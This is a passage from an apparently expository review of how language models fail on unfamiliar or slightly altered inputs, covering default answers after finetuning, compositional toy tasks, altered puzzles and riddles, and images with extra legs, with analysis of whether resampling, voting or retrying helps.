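The theory takes the distribution of θ as given. The worked example simply assumes a 2% success rate on unfamiliar inputs. Every formula would give the same result if that 10% of inputs were familiar but required too much computation, or had errors in their answer keys. Eckhardt and Lee's model also doesn't specify why some inputs fail more often. Littlewood and colleagues trace its central idea to the intuition that some parts of a programming task are harder than others for most people, which concerns difficulty rather than what the programmers had seen before.

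Bay and Yearick describe the inputs with θ = 0 as a "generalization limit" that no sampling budget can repair. Their proof relies only on θ being zero. A limit on generalization is one possible reason for the zero, but they do not test it against other explanations.

An input can be new to a model and still be easy. A model that has learned to add can add two large numbers that never appeared together in its training data, and its θ may be close to 1. The claim about unfamiliar inputs therefore holds only if something connects the gap in the training data to a low success rate. The gap might leave the model without a fact or skill that the answer requires, or lead it to apply a familiar method where that method doesn't work. In a vote, a missing fact could produce scattered guesses, like the birthdays, while a misapplied method could produce the same wrong answer repeatedly. Both patterns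 are consistent with the θ model, and a low θ isn't enough to distinguish them.

Drawing more samples from one finished model measures θ more precisely on each input, but it does not show what θ would have been with different training data.

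## Controlled training experiments: what models do with unfamiliar inputs

To test whether a gap in training causes failure, researchers can change the training data and keep the test inputs the same. Most such experiments use small models because training a large one from scratch is expensive. Finetuning an existing model is cheaper, but then researchers control only the last part of its training.

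### Reversion to a constant prediction

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, questioned a common belief of the time, that neural networks behave erratically on inputs unlike their training data and are often confidently wrong. They found a more orderly pattern. As inputs moved away from the training data, predictions tended to approach one constant value, whatever the input was. That value was often close to the best guess open to a network that cannot see its input at all, which they call the optimal constant solution:

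f* = argmin over f of (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ).

Here y₁ to y_N are the correct outputs in the training set, L is the loss, and f is a single output used for every input. For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, the best constant output is the frequency of each label in the training data. A classifier trained on 70% cats and 30% dogs should therefore drift towards "70% cat, 30% dog" as the image becomes unrecognizable. With squared error, the best constant output is the average of the training labels. Both are default answers, meaning the output (or spread of outputs) that a network falls back on when the input has little usable signal.

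The experiments covered eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. The shifts included blur, noise, sketches in place of photographs, and skin images from patients in other countries. To measure each shift, Kang and colleagues trained a simple, separate classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, so the measure did not depend on the main network's errors. The more easily this classifier separated the two sets, the closer the main network's predictions were to the constant.

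The evidence on text is weaker because Kang and colleagues used only misclassified Amazon reviews in the shifted test set, to make the shift larger. Networks tend to be less confident on inputs they get wrong, so these predictions might have been close to the constant even if the reviews were ordinary.

Each layer of a network multiplies its incoming signal by a matrix of weights, adds fixed numbers called biases and passes the result on. In the proposed mechanism, training adjusts the weights to the signals that training inputs produce, which fill only a small part of the space of possible signals. An unfamiliar input produces a signal that lies partly outside that region, and the multiplication removes much of the part outside. The signal therefore weakens from layer to layer, especially in the later ones, while the biases, which don't depend on the input, make up a growing share of the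 output. If the signal vanished altogether, the biases alone would determine the output. Kang and colleagues calculated this bias-only output for networks that recognize handwritten digits and small photographs, and it was close to the optimal constant in each case.

They also proved parts of this for a simplified type of network. Training pushes the weights of a very deep and wide network towards matrices that respond almost only to a single direction, and a signal outside that direction collapses. The proof that the biases match the best constant also assumes that the training examples closest to the boundary between classes have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, which need not be true.

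The pattern has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered images of digits to fool a classifier, the signals inside the network were stronger than for normal images, and the predictions were further from the constant. They suggest that the alterations, which are optimized against the network, align the signal with its weights. In the other exception, which involved no attack, a network that estimates age from photographs of faces gave higher and higher ages as they added speckled noise, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore trigger a feature that the network learned for something else and produce a confident wrong answer instead of a default one. If a language model made this kind of mistake, it would probably give the same wrong answer on repeated attempts.

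### Networks that do not revert

Some networks diverge instead of settling on a constant. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on the curve y = x² for x between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the outputs of the most common designs follow nearly straight lines. One such network returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct value is 40,000. Rocha and colleagues limit this result to networks that output unbounded numbers and have no normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network.

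Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a related result for idealized networks of infinite width. A single normalization layer keeps the expected output bounded on every input, however far from the training data. Without one, the output grows without limit for some training sets. Language models normally contain many normalization layers. The bound matters for resampling because if one token's raw score kept growing, that token would soon take nearly all the probability, and nearly every draw would be the same. But a bounded score can still be large enough to make one wrong answer dominate, and a bounded output can still vary.

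Networks can also be right far outside their training range. Rocha and colleagues give the example of y = |x|, which consists of two straight lines. A network trained on a range containing the corner continues both lines with essentially no error at any distance. Whether a network fails on an input therefore depends on whether the rule it has learned still gives the right answer there, not on the input's distance from the training data.

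Language models also have more than one constant to fall back on. Bau and Andreas (2021), in *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, trained small models on English, Finnish and Mandarin text, then gave them contexts whose last word was very unlikely after the words before it, as in "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate". They could predict the models' next word fairly well by combining two simpler distributions:

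p(next word) ∝ p(next word | earlier words)^λ₁ × p(next word | last word)^λ₂.

The exponents λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part of the context. Each part was familiar on its own, and the models used both even though the combination was new. A language model given a strange question may likewise produce an answer of the right type, such as a date when the question asks for one.

### The blind guess after finetuning

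Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, applied the idea of a default answer to Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta that is now several generations old. They argue that finetuning has different effects on familiar and unfamiliar examples. For a familiar question, pretraining has already connected the question with its answer, so the model can learn to give that answer. For an unfamiliar one, the connection is largely missing. The model can still reduce its loss by learning what kinds of answers unfamiliar questions have in the finetuning data. The best guess of this kind is

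P_unf(y) = argmin over P(y) of Σ L(P(y), sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar finetuning examples,

where sᵢ is the training signal for example i, such as its target answer. The question does not appear in P(y), so the guess is the same for all unfamiliar questions. In ordinary supervised finetuning, the loss on each example is −log P(sᵢ), and the total is smallest when P gives each answer its frequency among the unfamiliar examples. This is the optimal constant solution again, but calculated only from the finetuning examples that pretraining did not cover.

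Kang and colleagues ranked questions by unfamiliarity using the pretrained model's own performance. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, they sampled 12 answers to each question before finetuning and counted the wrong ones. They then tested what the model says when it doesn't give the correct answer, and whether the finetuning data determines that response. Using this ranking to test whether unfamiliar questions have low success rates would be circular, because it already defines unfamiliarity by wrong answers.

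The first experiment used two models finetuned on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. In the first model's training data, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second model's, they were spread evenly on familiar questions, but on unfamiliar questions half were B and half were C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards 25% for each letter, while the second model's moved towards half B and half C, even on questions whose correct answer was A or D.

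Researchers trained three models on TriviaQA. The first was trained on the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question, and it gave that reply more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third, a control, had the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, and its replies did not vary with unfamiliarity. The second model's behavior therefore came from attaching the labels to unfamiliar questions, not from the number of labels.

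The same pattern appeared with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. On MMLU, Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four letters earns −1.75 on average. When declining to answer also earned −3, guessing was better than declining, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. It increasingly declined them when declining earned 0.

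Scoring models, which best-of-n selection relies on, also have default outputs for unfamiliar inputs. A scoring model whose unfamiliar training examples were all correct answers gave high scores to unfamiliar answers, right or wrong. Best-of-n selection with such a model would favour the attempts it scores least reliably. Kang and colleagues trained a more cautious scoring model on data in which unfamiliar answers mostly had low scores, then used its scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. In the resulting language model's plot summaries, 80% of the claims were true, compared with 54% after training with an ordinary scoring model.

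Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory describes completely unfamiliar questions, whereas many real ones are partly familiar. In one of their examples, they asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, a puppet series, and the ordinarily finetuned model described a small, yellow, furry dog called Sam who lives with a boy. The description is false, but it clearly uses the title, so the guess depends on the question. This fits Bau and Andreas's finding better than the idea of a single constant answer.

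*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) gives a stricter test of whether a guess is really blind. Researchers train models on generated biographies, then ask about people who do not appear in them. With no information about a person, a model can do no better on average than predict each attribute's overall frequencies, which gives a known baseline loss. A higher loss indicates that the model favours particular wrong answers more confidently than a blind guess would, so its errors are more concentrated than the blind-guess formula predicts.

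Training on unfamiliar facts may also harm answers to familiar questions. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) examines this in newer models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. It compares finetuning on known facts alone with finetuning on an equal mix of known and unknown facts, and separately tests the models on facts they could reliably recall before finetuning.

### What a blind guess does to repeated attempts

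Suppose a model draws its answer to every unfamiliar question from the same distribution, G. If the correct answer is a, the per-input success rate θ is G(a). Each new attempt is another draw from G, so later attempts contain no more information about the question than the first.

When G is spread evenly over four letters, θ is 25%. Ten attempts include the correct letter 94% of the time, but a vote among them is no more accurate than a single random guess. When G is split evenly between B and C, θ is 50% on questions whose answer is B or C and zero on the rest. The average success rate is still 25% if the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, but on half the questions no attempt is ever correct, so even a perfect checker could not help.

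The shape of G also determines whether repeated attempts produce different errors. If G covers all 365 possible birthdays about equally, ten attempts will probably give ten different dates, and the disagreement is a useful warning. If G puts 95% of its probability on one stock answer, all ten attempts agree 60% of the time, even though the model has no information about the question. Taking a vote over many attempts then gives the stock answer to every unfamiliar question, and the vote is right only as often as that answer is correct.

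A higher temperature evens out the guesses, so it can turn concentrated errors into scattered ones, but G remains the same for every question.

Retrying can still succeed when there are few possible answers. With a checker that recognizes the right birthday, a thousand blind guesses include it about 94% of the time, so high coverage on such questions is weak evidence of knowledge. Blind guessing would practically never produce a working program of several hundred lines, because there are too many possible outputs. And if finetuning has made "I don't know" the default, every attempt gives that same reply, which isn't an error but leaves the checker no candidate answers to test.

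### DataAlchemy: familiar operations in new combinations

A model that lacks a skill can fail differently from one that lacks a fact, where a blind guess is natural. Zhao and colleagues found this with the letter puzzles, which they generate in an environment called DataAlchemy. They trained models from scratch, with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters.

Each puzzle consists of a word and tags that name the operations to carry out, in order. F1 shifts each letter thirteen places through the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. For APPLE with the tags F1 and F2, the model should write the intermediate result NCCYR and then the answer CCYRN. For APPLE with F2 twice, it should write PPLEA and then PLEAP. An attempt counts as an exact match only if every step and the answer are correct.

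Zhao and colleagues trained models on pairs of operations. The models scored 100% exact match on pairs from the training set. When they were trained on three of the four possible pairs and tested on the fourth, they scored 0.01%. They scored 0% when an operation missing from training made up one or both halves of the test pair.

A model that has seen only F1 cannot learn what the tag F2 stands for, and neither could a person, so its failure on F2 is weak evidence about its reasoning. The test with three training pairs is fairer, because the model has already seen both operations in both positions.

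Even the 0.01% accuracy seems to be luck. Zhao and colleagues trace the few correct answers to words like ANAN, which becomes NANA under either operation, so a model that applies the wrong one still gets the right result. Exactly 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter words have this property, or about 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%.

The wrong answers were systematic. In the test with three training pairs, the models always wrote the intermediate step correctly and then almost always gave a wrong answer. In one published example, a model trained only on F1 followed by F2 was asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first step, but then wrote the tag F2 and shifted the letters one position to get HFCU. The correct answer is HUSP, because F1 rotates each letter thirteen places through the alphabet and doing so twice restores the original. The model applied the routine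 it had practised, so its answer would change with the word, but repeated attempts at the same word would still tend to produce the same mistake.

Exact-match scoring also misses some correct answers. Rotation and shifting give the same final result in either order, so a model trained only on F1 followed by F2 got every final answer right on F2 followed by F1. Its exact match was still 0% because it wrote the wrong intermediate step each time. Zhao and colleagues removed this shortcut by adding a third operation, which reverses the word. Models trained on shifting followed by reversing got both the steps and the answers wrong every time when tested on the opposite order. In two other tests with reversal, models that had seen three of the four pairs got about 9% and 10% of the answers right on new combinations.

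Several of the failures occurred on puzzles easier than the training ones. Models trained on four-letter words scored 0% on words of two, three, five and six letters. Zhao and colleagues finetuned two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which reached 100% on puzzles with two operations but scored 0% on puzzles with one, although a single operation is only part of the task they had just learned. Greater difficulty cannot explain failures on easier puzzles, so these failures are stronger evidence that unfamiliarity is the cause than failures on longer puzzles would be.

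### What the temperature sweep adds

Zhao and colleagues ran the main experiments at a temperature of 0.00001. At that temperature, a token whose raw score is 0.01 below the top token's is e^1000 times less likely to be chosen. Sampling again would almost always have returned the same output, so the main results show only the output formed from each model's highest-scoring tokens.

Their temperature sweep is therefore more relevant to resampling. The results hardly changed up to a temperature of 1, where less likely answers could realistically appear. If the models had often ranked the correct chain a close second, accuracy should have risen noticeably. At the highest temperatures, the output was close to random, so a model would get even the four letters of the answer right, ignoring the intermediate step, only about once in 456,976 attempts.

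The sweep still doesn't test the strong claim that further attempts never help, because Zhao and colleagues report average accuracy, not coverage over many attempts at the same puzzle. If every puzzle had a success rate of 0.01% at temperature 1, a perfect checker would find a correct answer for about 63% of puzzles within 10,000 attempts. If the same average came entirely from words like ANAN, extra attempts would add nothing. The published averages don't distinguish these cases, though a handful of retries would probably be useless in both.

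### Repair with a little new data

Zhao and colleagues then finetuned their models on data that included some of the missing puzzles. Three in every 20,000 examples were generally enough for the models to learn the new transformation quickly. The architecture had not changed, so the models must have been capable of the task all along, and missing data is the most likely cause of the earlier failures. The result also shows that a very small gap in the training data can reduce the success rate to almost zero.

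Zhao and colleagues call finetuning a patch because its benefits did not extend far beyond the added examples. In a related test, models had to handle known letters in new arrangements. They recovered quickly when the added examples were close to the test words, but gained very little when three letters had to change. Larger models learned the added cases faster but still failed on cases the new data did not cover.

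Facts can be harder to add than routines because each arbitrary fact has to be learned separately, whereas a few puzzles can be enough for a model to learn a rule that covers thousands of words. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) tested a model finetuned on material from a new domain. The model answered up to 80% of questions correctly when they resembled the finetuning data. It retrieved nothing about newly introduced entities with uncommon names, and it scored 0% on questions that required more advanced reasoning about the new material.

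### Newer experiments on combining skills

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 contradict the view that the DataAlchemy results hold generally. In the clearest case, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a small model learned by reinforcement learning to follow a chain of links to its end. The training problems needed at most four steps, yet the model solved every test problem, including some that needed eleven. It had learned to move along one link at a time, which works for a chain of any length. The network that learned y = |x| had also learned a rule that held outside its training range.

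*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) reports that transformers generalize to new combinations when their training data contains written reasoning steps. DataAlchemy's training data also contains such steps, so the steps alone are not sufficient. The variety of the training data may explain part of the difference. In an experiment on images, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on unseen combinations of features. More examples of the same combinations did not solve the problem, but a wider range of combinations helped. By that standard, DataAlchemy's training sets are extremely narrow. If every training puzzle has the tags F1 and F2, a model can ignore the tags without increasing its loss, so training does not teach it to respond when they change.

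The results for models that already had broad pretraining are mixed:

- *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach models separate mathematical skills. Accuracy on the individual skills often exceeded 69%, but in almost all cases the models failed on problems that required two of them together.
- *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to write programs that simulate moving objects. The model passed every test on 60% to 70% of problems with unseen combinations, such as a moving box with gravity. On problems with a qualitatively new kind of motion, it stayed near zero.
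- *Select and Improve* (2026) gave models chains of algebra problems. Reinforcement learning extended their ability from two-part chains to chains of three to five parts, but only if earlier finetuning had included some two-part examples. Without those examples it brought no improvement, even though the models could solve the separate parts.

*RL Grokking Recipe* attributes its success to programs being able to combine two skills by joining separate pieces of code, with no new line of reasoning. Many of OMEGA's problems, by contrast, seem to need the skills to interact. *Select and Improve* notes that its result conflicts with earlier work in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills they already had. That work used string puzzles much like DataAlchemy's, but with 24 operations, according to *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which reuses the puzzles. The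 conditions under which models learn to combine skills remain unsettled, but models clearly do not always fail on new combinations.

### An experiment that counts repeated attempts

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled the training data and measured coverage over 128 attempts. They trained 100-million-parameter models on arithmetic word problems that needed two to ten operations. An attempt counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

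With up to 128 attempts per problem, the model solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond its training range, but almost none with 15 to 20. The results in both ranges agree with the weak claim about unfamiliar inputs, but only those for 15 to 20 operations come close to the strong claim.

Longer problems are also harder, which complicates the comparison, but a constant error rate per operation would probably not produce so sharp a drop. If the model got each operation right 80% of the time, it would solve a problem with 20 operations in about 1.2% of attempts, and at least one of 128 attempts would succeed about 77% of the time. Coverage near zero suggests that the model gets worse at individual operations, or at planning their order, on longer problems.

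In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues separated familiarity from difficulty by changing the setting of the story while keeping the arithmetic the same. They pretrained versions of a model on problems of every length in one setting but only the simplest problems in a second, and varied the share of examples from the second setting. All versions then went through the same reinforcement learning on both settings. The model failed to transfer its skill to the second setting if those examples had made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, but at 1% it could solve even problems with 20 operations there. The test problems and the reinforcement learning were identical, so the difference in coverage must come from the pretraining data.

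Reinforcement learning, like retrying, doesn't help when every attempt fails, because it works by generating many attempts and strengthening the successful ones. Zhang and colleagues found that training on problems just beyond the original range improved coverage on harder problems by as much as 42%. Training on familiar problems raised the success rate of single attempts at those problems but left coverage on them unchanged.

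### How far the toy results carry over

None of these experiments controlled the full training data of a leading reasoning model. Zhao and colleagues argue that their results extend to real models, because LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B failed in similar ways after finetuning. But that finetuning ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about three million examples counting repeats, all from a narrow family of puzzles. It may have suppressed more flexible behavior the models had before. Their results also differed on new combinations of familiar operations, where LLaMA3-8B reached 8.5% exact match and the larger Qwen3-14B only 0.01%.

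The causal result applies to large models better than the failure rates do. Changing only the training data can move the success rate on a fixed input from almost zero to almost one, and nothing in the mechanism limits this effect to small models. But leading models train on an enormous variety of instructions, so far fewer combinations are new to them, and they have many more general procedures that might work on a new combination. A failure rate of nearly 100% on new pairs of letter operations is therefore a poor estimate of how often a large model fails on an unusual request.

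It is also unclear how the exposure a model needs changes with the size of its training set. In the word-problem experiment, 1% of pretraining was enough and 0.1% was not. Zhang and colleagues varied the share while holding the total fixed, so their results don't show whether the share or the absolute amount matters. If the share matters, most specialist subjects fall below the threshold in a large model's training data. If the absolute amount matters, the model needed at most 100 million tokens (1% of the experiment's 10 billion), and a collection of many trillions of tokens could contain that much on thousands of subjects.

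## Tests that alter familiar problems

Researchers who cannot see a model's training data can still be fairly sure that it includes famous riddles and puzzles, because many websites publish them with their solutions. A researcher can change a detail in one of these problems so that the usual answer becomes wrong, then give the model both versions. The altered version is probably rare or absent in the training data. Because the two versions differ by only a few words, topic and format can't explain a large gap in accuracy.

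Researchers can also predict which wrong answer the model will give. If it has learned to connect the wording with the usual answer, its wrong answers should match that answer, and researchers can count how often they do. Frequent matches suggest that the model's errors are concentrated on one answer, but only repeated attempts at the same problem can confirm this.

### Voting on unusual solutions

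Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, combined altered inputs with majority voting. They asked models to grade worked solutions to simple equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. An ordinary solution collects the terms and gets x = −6. An altered one takes less usual steps, such as doubling both sides first. Unlike in the puzzle tests, a valid solution stays valid and only looks unfamiliar.

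The models had to judge 1,080 ordinary solutions and 1,080 altered ones. For each, they had to say whether the final answer was correct, whether every step was valid, and which step, if any, was the first wrong one. A third of each set had no errors, a third had an error that led to a wrong final answer, and a third had an invalid step but a correct final answer.

Mazdarani and Toxtli compared a single reply, made by always choosing the top-scoring token, with a vote among seven replies at a temperature of 0.3. The table shows how accurately the models judged the final answer before any finetuning.

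| Model | Ordinary, single reply | Ordinary, vote | Altered, single reply | Altered, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 97.69% | 85.83% | 76.30% | 32.04% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.61% | 86.85% | 71.67% | 34.35% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 96.48% | 65.56% | 67.87% | 25.00% |

The question has two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. With voting, all three models scored lower than that on the altered solutions. Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that voting reinforces a wrong rule when a model applies it consistently. This fits the proof that voting converges on the most common answer even when that answer is wrong.

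However, voting can't explain the whole drop. A vote among seven replies goes wrong only if at least four of them are wrong. If GPT-OSS 20B's sampled replies had been as accurate as its single replies, 23.7% of them would have been wrong. At most 41.5% of the votes could then have gone wrong, for an accuracy of at least 58.5%. The actual accuracy was 32.04%, so at most 61% of the sampled replies were right. The change in temperature, or something in how the replies were processed, must have caused part of the drop. Mazdarani and Toxtli do not report the accuracy of single replies at a temperature of 0.3, which would separate the two effects.

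The voted judgments also contradict each other. On altered solutions without errors, GPT-OSS 20B's votes correctly identified no wrong step 95.83% of the time, but called the whole solution valid only 18.61% of the time. So on at least three quarters of these solutions, the votes identified no wrong step but didn't call the solution valid. This looks more like trouble with the three-part reply format than a misunderstanding of algebra. Voting also hurt two of the three models on ordinary solutions, so unfamiliarity isn't the only reason it failed.

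The single replies are better evidence that unfamiliar solutions cause errors. GPT-OSS 20B rejected 1.67% of the valid ordinary solutions and 75.56% of the valid altered ones. The other two models rejected 6% to 8% of the valid ordinary solutions and about 85% of the valid altered ones.

Mazdarani and Toxtli then finetuned the models on 27,000 graded solutions, two thirds of them altered. Finetuning raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy at finding the first wrong step in altered solutions from 14.35% to 44.91%, and voting raised it further to 81.67%. Voting still lowered the finetuned GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy on final answers, from 73.33% to 63.89%. After finetuning, Phi-4-Reasoning approved nearly everything, and it caught 2.22% of the wrong final answers in altered solutions with a single reply and none with voting.

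### A famous puzzle made easy

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed a few words or numbers in each of 97 well-known puzzles to make the answer obvious. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver has to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

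The chameleons cannot all become the same colour. Each meeting removes one chameleon from each of two colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colours either stays the same or changes by three. If all the chameleons were one colour, the difference between the other two colours would be zero. This is possible only if two colours start with a difference that is a multiple of three, and here the differences are 2, 2 and 4.

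The altered puzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Now each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon, so the answer is yes.

The text of the altered puzzle is almost identical to the original. In the training data, the argument about differences and the answer "no" usually follow the original, so the model is likely to begin with that argument. Each sentence it writes becomes part of the input for the next and makes the familiar ending more likely. A fresh attempt discards those sentences but starts from the same puzzle with the same weights, so it will probably repeat the argument and the answer.

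Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of attempts begin with the memorised argument, and that a tenth of these still reach the correct answer, "yes", because they use the new number. The other 10% pair off the chameleons and also answer correctly, so the per-input success rate θ is 19%. Ten attempts include a correct one 88% of the time, so retrying works well for anyone who can check the reasoning. But a vote among seven attempts is right only 3% of the time.

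A model can reuse a memorised argument without repeating the memorised answer. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, applied the argument about differences to the altered puzzle and answered "yes". But its solution showed only that the argument no longer rules out all the chameleons becoming the same colour, and did not show how they could.

All ten models that Malek and colleagues tested on the full set did worse on the easy versions. Accuracy fell from 75.3% to 19.6% for GPT-4o, from 93.8% to 62.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 87.6% to 74.2% for o3. Human annotators found reasoning that nearly copied the solution to the original puzzle in 22 of o1's 39 wrong answers and 31 of GPT-4o's 78. Each model answered each puzzle once, so the results show how common the memorised solution is across puzzles, but not how often a second attempt would repeat it.

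### Riddles with the trick removed

A newer test, *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), does include repeated attempts. It took 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed. Nine models answered every riddle ten times at a temperature of 1. They were right 84.9% of the time on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. The 100 human participants did better on the altered versions, answering 80.5% correctly, compared with 50.5% on the originals.

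In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model treated the riddle as a trick question. This measure is looser than counting matches with the familiar answer, because it would also count errors based on a new trick.

Fascendini and colleagues report averages over the ten attempts but not how often all ten failed, so it is unclear how much retrying would have helped.

To test whether memorisation caused the errors, they gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The best models reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. General ability would probably have moved both scores in the same direction, so this pattern is good evidence that memorised text causes some of the errors.

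### Animals with an extra leg

The most complete results on repeated attempts come from tests with images. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used image-editing software to add a leg to pictures of 23 birds and 68 mammals. They showed each picture at three sizes and asked five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how many legs the animal had. The models were right 2.12% of the time, and 94.14% of their wrong answers gave the normal number of legs. On a smaller set of unaltered images, all five models answered every question correctly.

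The full test also covers altered logos, flags, chessboards, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. Vo and colleagues ran it five times with two models, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. A single attempt was correct 17.89% of the time on average. If every question had this success rate, five attempts would include a correct answer for about 63% of the questions, but they included one for only 26.55%. The four further attempts therefore produced a correct answer for only about one in ten of the questions that the first attempt got wrong. On average, 92.79% of the attempts at a question gave the same answer, so a vote would rarely have changed the result. The models' stated confidence averaged 91.25%.

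For this test, the weak claim about resampling clearly holds. The strong claim nearly holds for voting, but not for retrying, which raised coverage by almost nine percentage points.

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with newer models. They made 554 pairs of images, each with a normal image and an altered one, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. In 77% of their errors on altered images, the models gave the normal count. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on normal images, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones. Humans scored 97.5% on the altered images, although each human answer was a majority vote among 25 people, which removes occasional slips.

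### Are the altered versions harder?

An alteration can make a problem harder as well as less familiar, and Mazdarani and Toxtli do little to separate these effects. Some of their altered solutions involve squaring both sides and then discarding false answers, which is harder to follow than collecting terms. They do not report results for each type of alteration.

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) describes a way to alter logic puzzles while keeping their difficulty roughly the same. In each puzzle, several people make statements about one another. A program changes all or part of one person's statement and keeps the new puzzle only if it has exactly one solution, and that solution differs from the original. The same method of reasoning solves both puzzles.

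Malek and colleagues made the puzzles easier, so greater difficulty can't explain the failures. They then rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles in new settings with the same logic. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever fans of two different teams meet. All nine models compared did better on the rewritten puzzles than on the easy versions that resembled the originals. GPT-4o scored 58% on the original puzzles, 33% on the easy versions and 52% on the rewritten ones, so avoiding the familiar wording recovered most of its loss. For o1 the scores were 77%, 50% and 59%. Most of its loss remained, so the familiar wording explains only part of the failure for some models.

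A model might fail on images because it cannot see or count well enough. Counting difficulty does matter in *CounterCount*, where accuracy on altered images fell from 69% when the correct count was two to 20% when it was seven or more. But accuracy was also low when the correct count was zero or one, which should be easiest. Most of these images had a part missing, and the models still tended to give the normal count.

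Vo and colleagues tested more directly whether information about an extra leg reaches the model. They trained a simple classifier on the output of the image-processing part of a small open model. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.26% accuracy, while the complete model scored 49.71%, no better than chance. The extra leg was therefore detectable inside the model, but the model still answered "four" for almost every five-legged animal.

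*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) also reports a training experiment with two small Qwen models. Before training, they scored 0% on the animals with an extra leg, although they counted almost perfectly on animal images without a misleading expectation. After training on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals with varying numbers of legs, they scored between 21.8% and 34.6%, but the improvement did not extend to other objects.

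### Are they ambiguous?

A slightly altered version of a famous riddle may look like a typo, so a helpful reader might answer the original instead. Some altered riddles also have more than one good answer. Fascendini and colleagues found this while scoring the replies, so they accepted any answer that resolved the riddle logically. For "Has keys and can open locks", they accepted both a locksmith and a keychain. The models still did much worse on the altered riddles than on the originals.

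In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variations on 25 classic puzzles. If a model gave an unintended but logically valid answer, they reworded the puzzle to rule out the reading that allowed it. They also rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variations to narrow the possible answers, for example by offering three choices. They ran their tests at a temperature of 0, so the results provide little evidence about resampling.

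The number of legs in an image is usually clear, but a model might treat an extra leg as a mistake in the picture and report the animal's normal number. Alzahrani and colleagues tested this by telling the models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. Average accuracy on the altered images rose by only 4.3 percentage points, to 53.8%, so misunderstanding the task explains little of the gap.

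### Unfamiliar inputs without a famous double

All of these tests use inputs that closely resemble material the model has learned well. The wrong answers agree because the model tends to give the familiar answer instead of the correct one. When an input resembles nothing familiar, there may be no such answer for the samples to share. The tests are therefore good evidence that wrong answers agree on slightly altered problems, but errors on less familiar inputs may not agree as often.

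Malek and colleagues tested models on unfamiliar material without a memorised answer. They asked models to pick the negation of a logical formula from four options and replaced the usual single-letter names with random 20-character strings, which produce token sequences that training data is unlikely to contain. On the most complex formulas, six of seven models scored 2 to 18 percentage points lower with the random strings. On the simplest formulas, scores did not consistently fall. Rare strings alone thus reduced accuracy much less than adding an extra leg to a familiar animal did.

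Models do not always favour a known solution. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) describes an experiment that removed clues from public logic puzzles so that the original solution became one of several valid ones. Three open models chose the original at most 1.3 percentage points more often than a forecast based on common ways of searching for a solution predicted, with margins of error of around five points. No one knows how often the puzzles appeared in these models' training data. The puzzles are also much less famous than the riddles, so the models may never have memorised the solutions.

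### What newer models do

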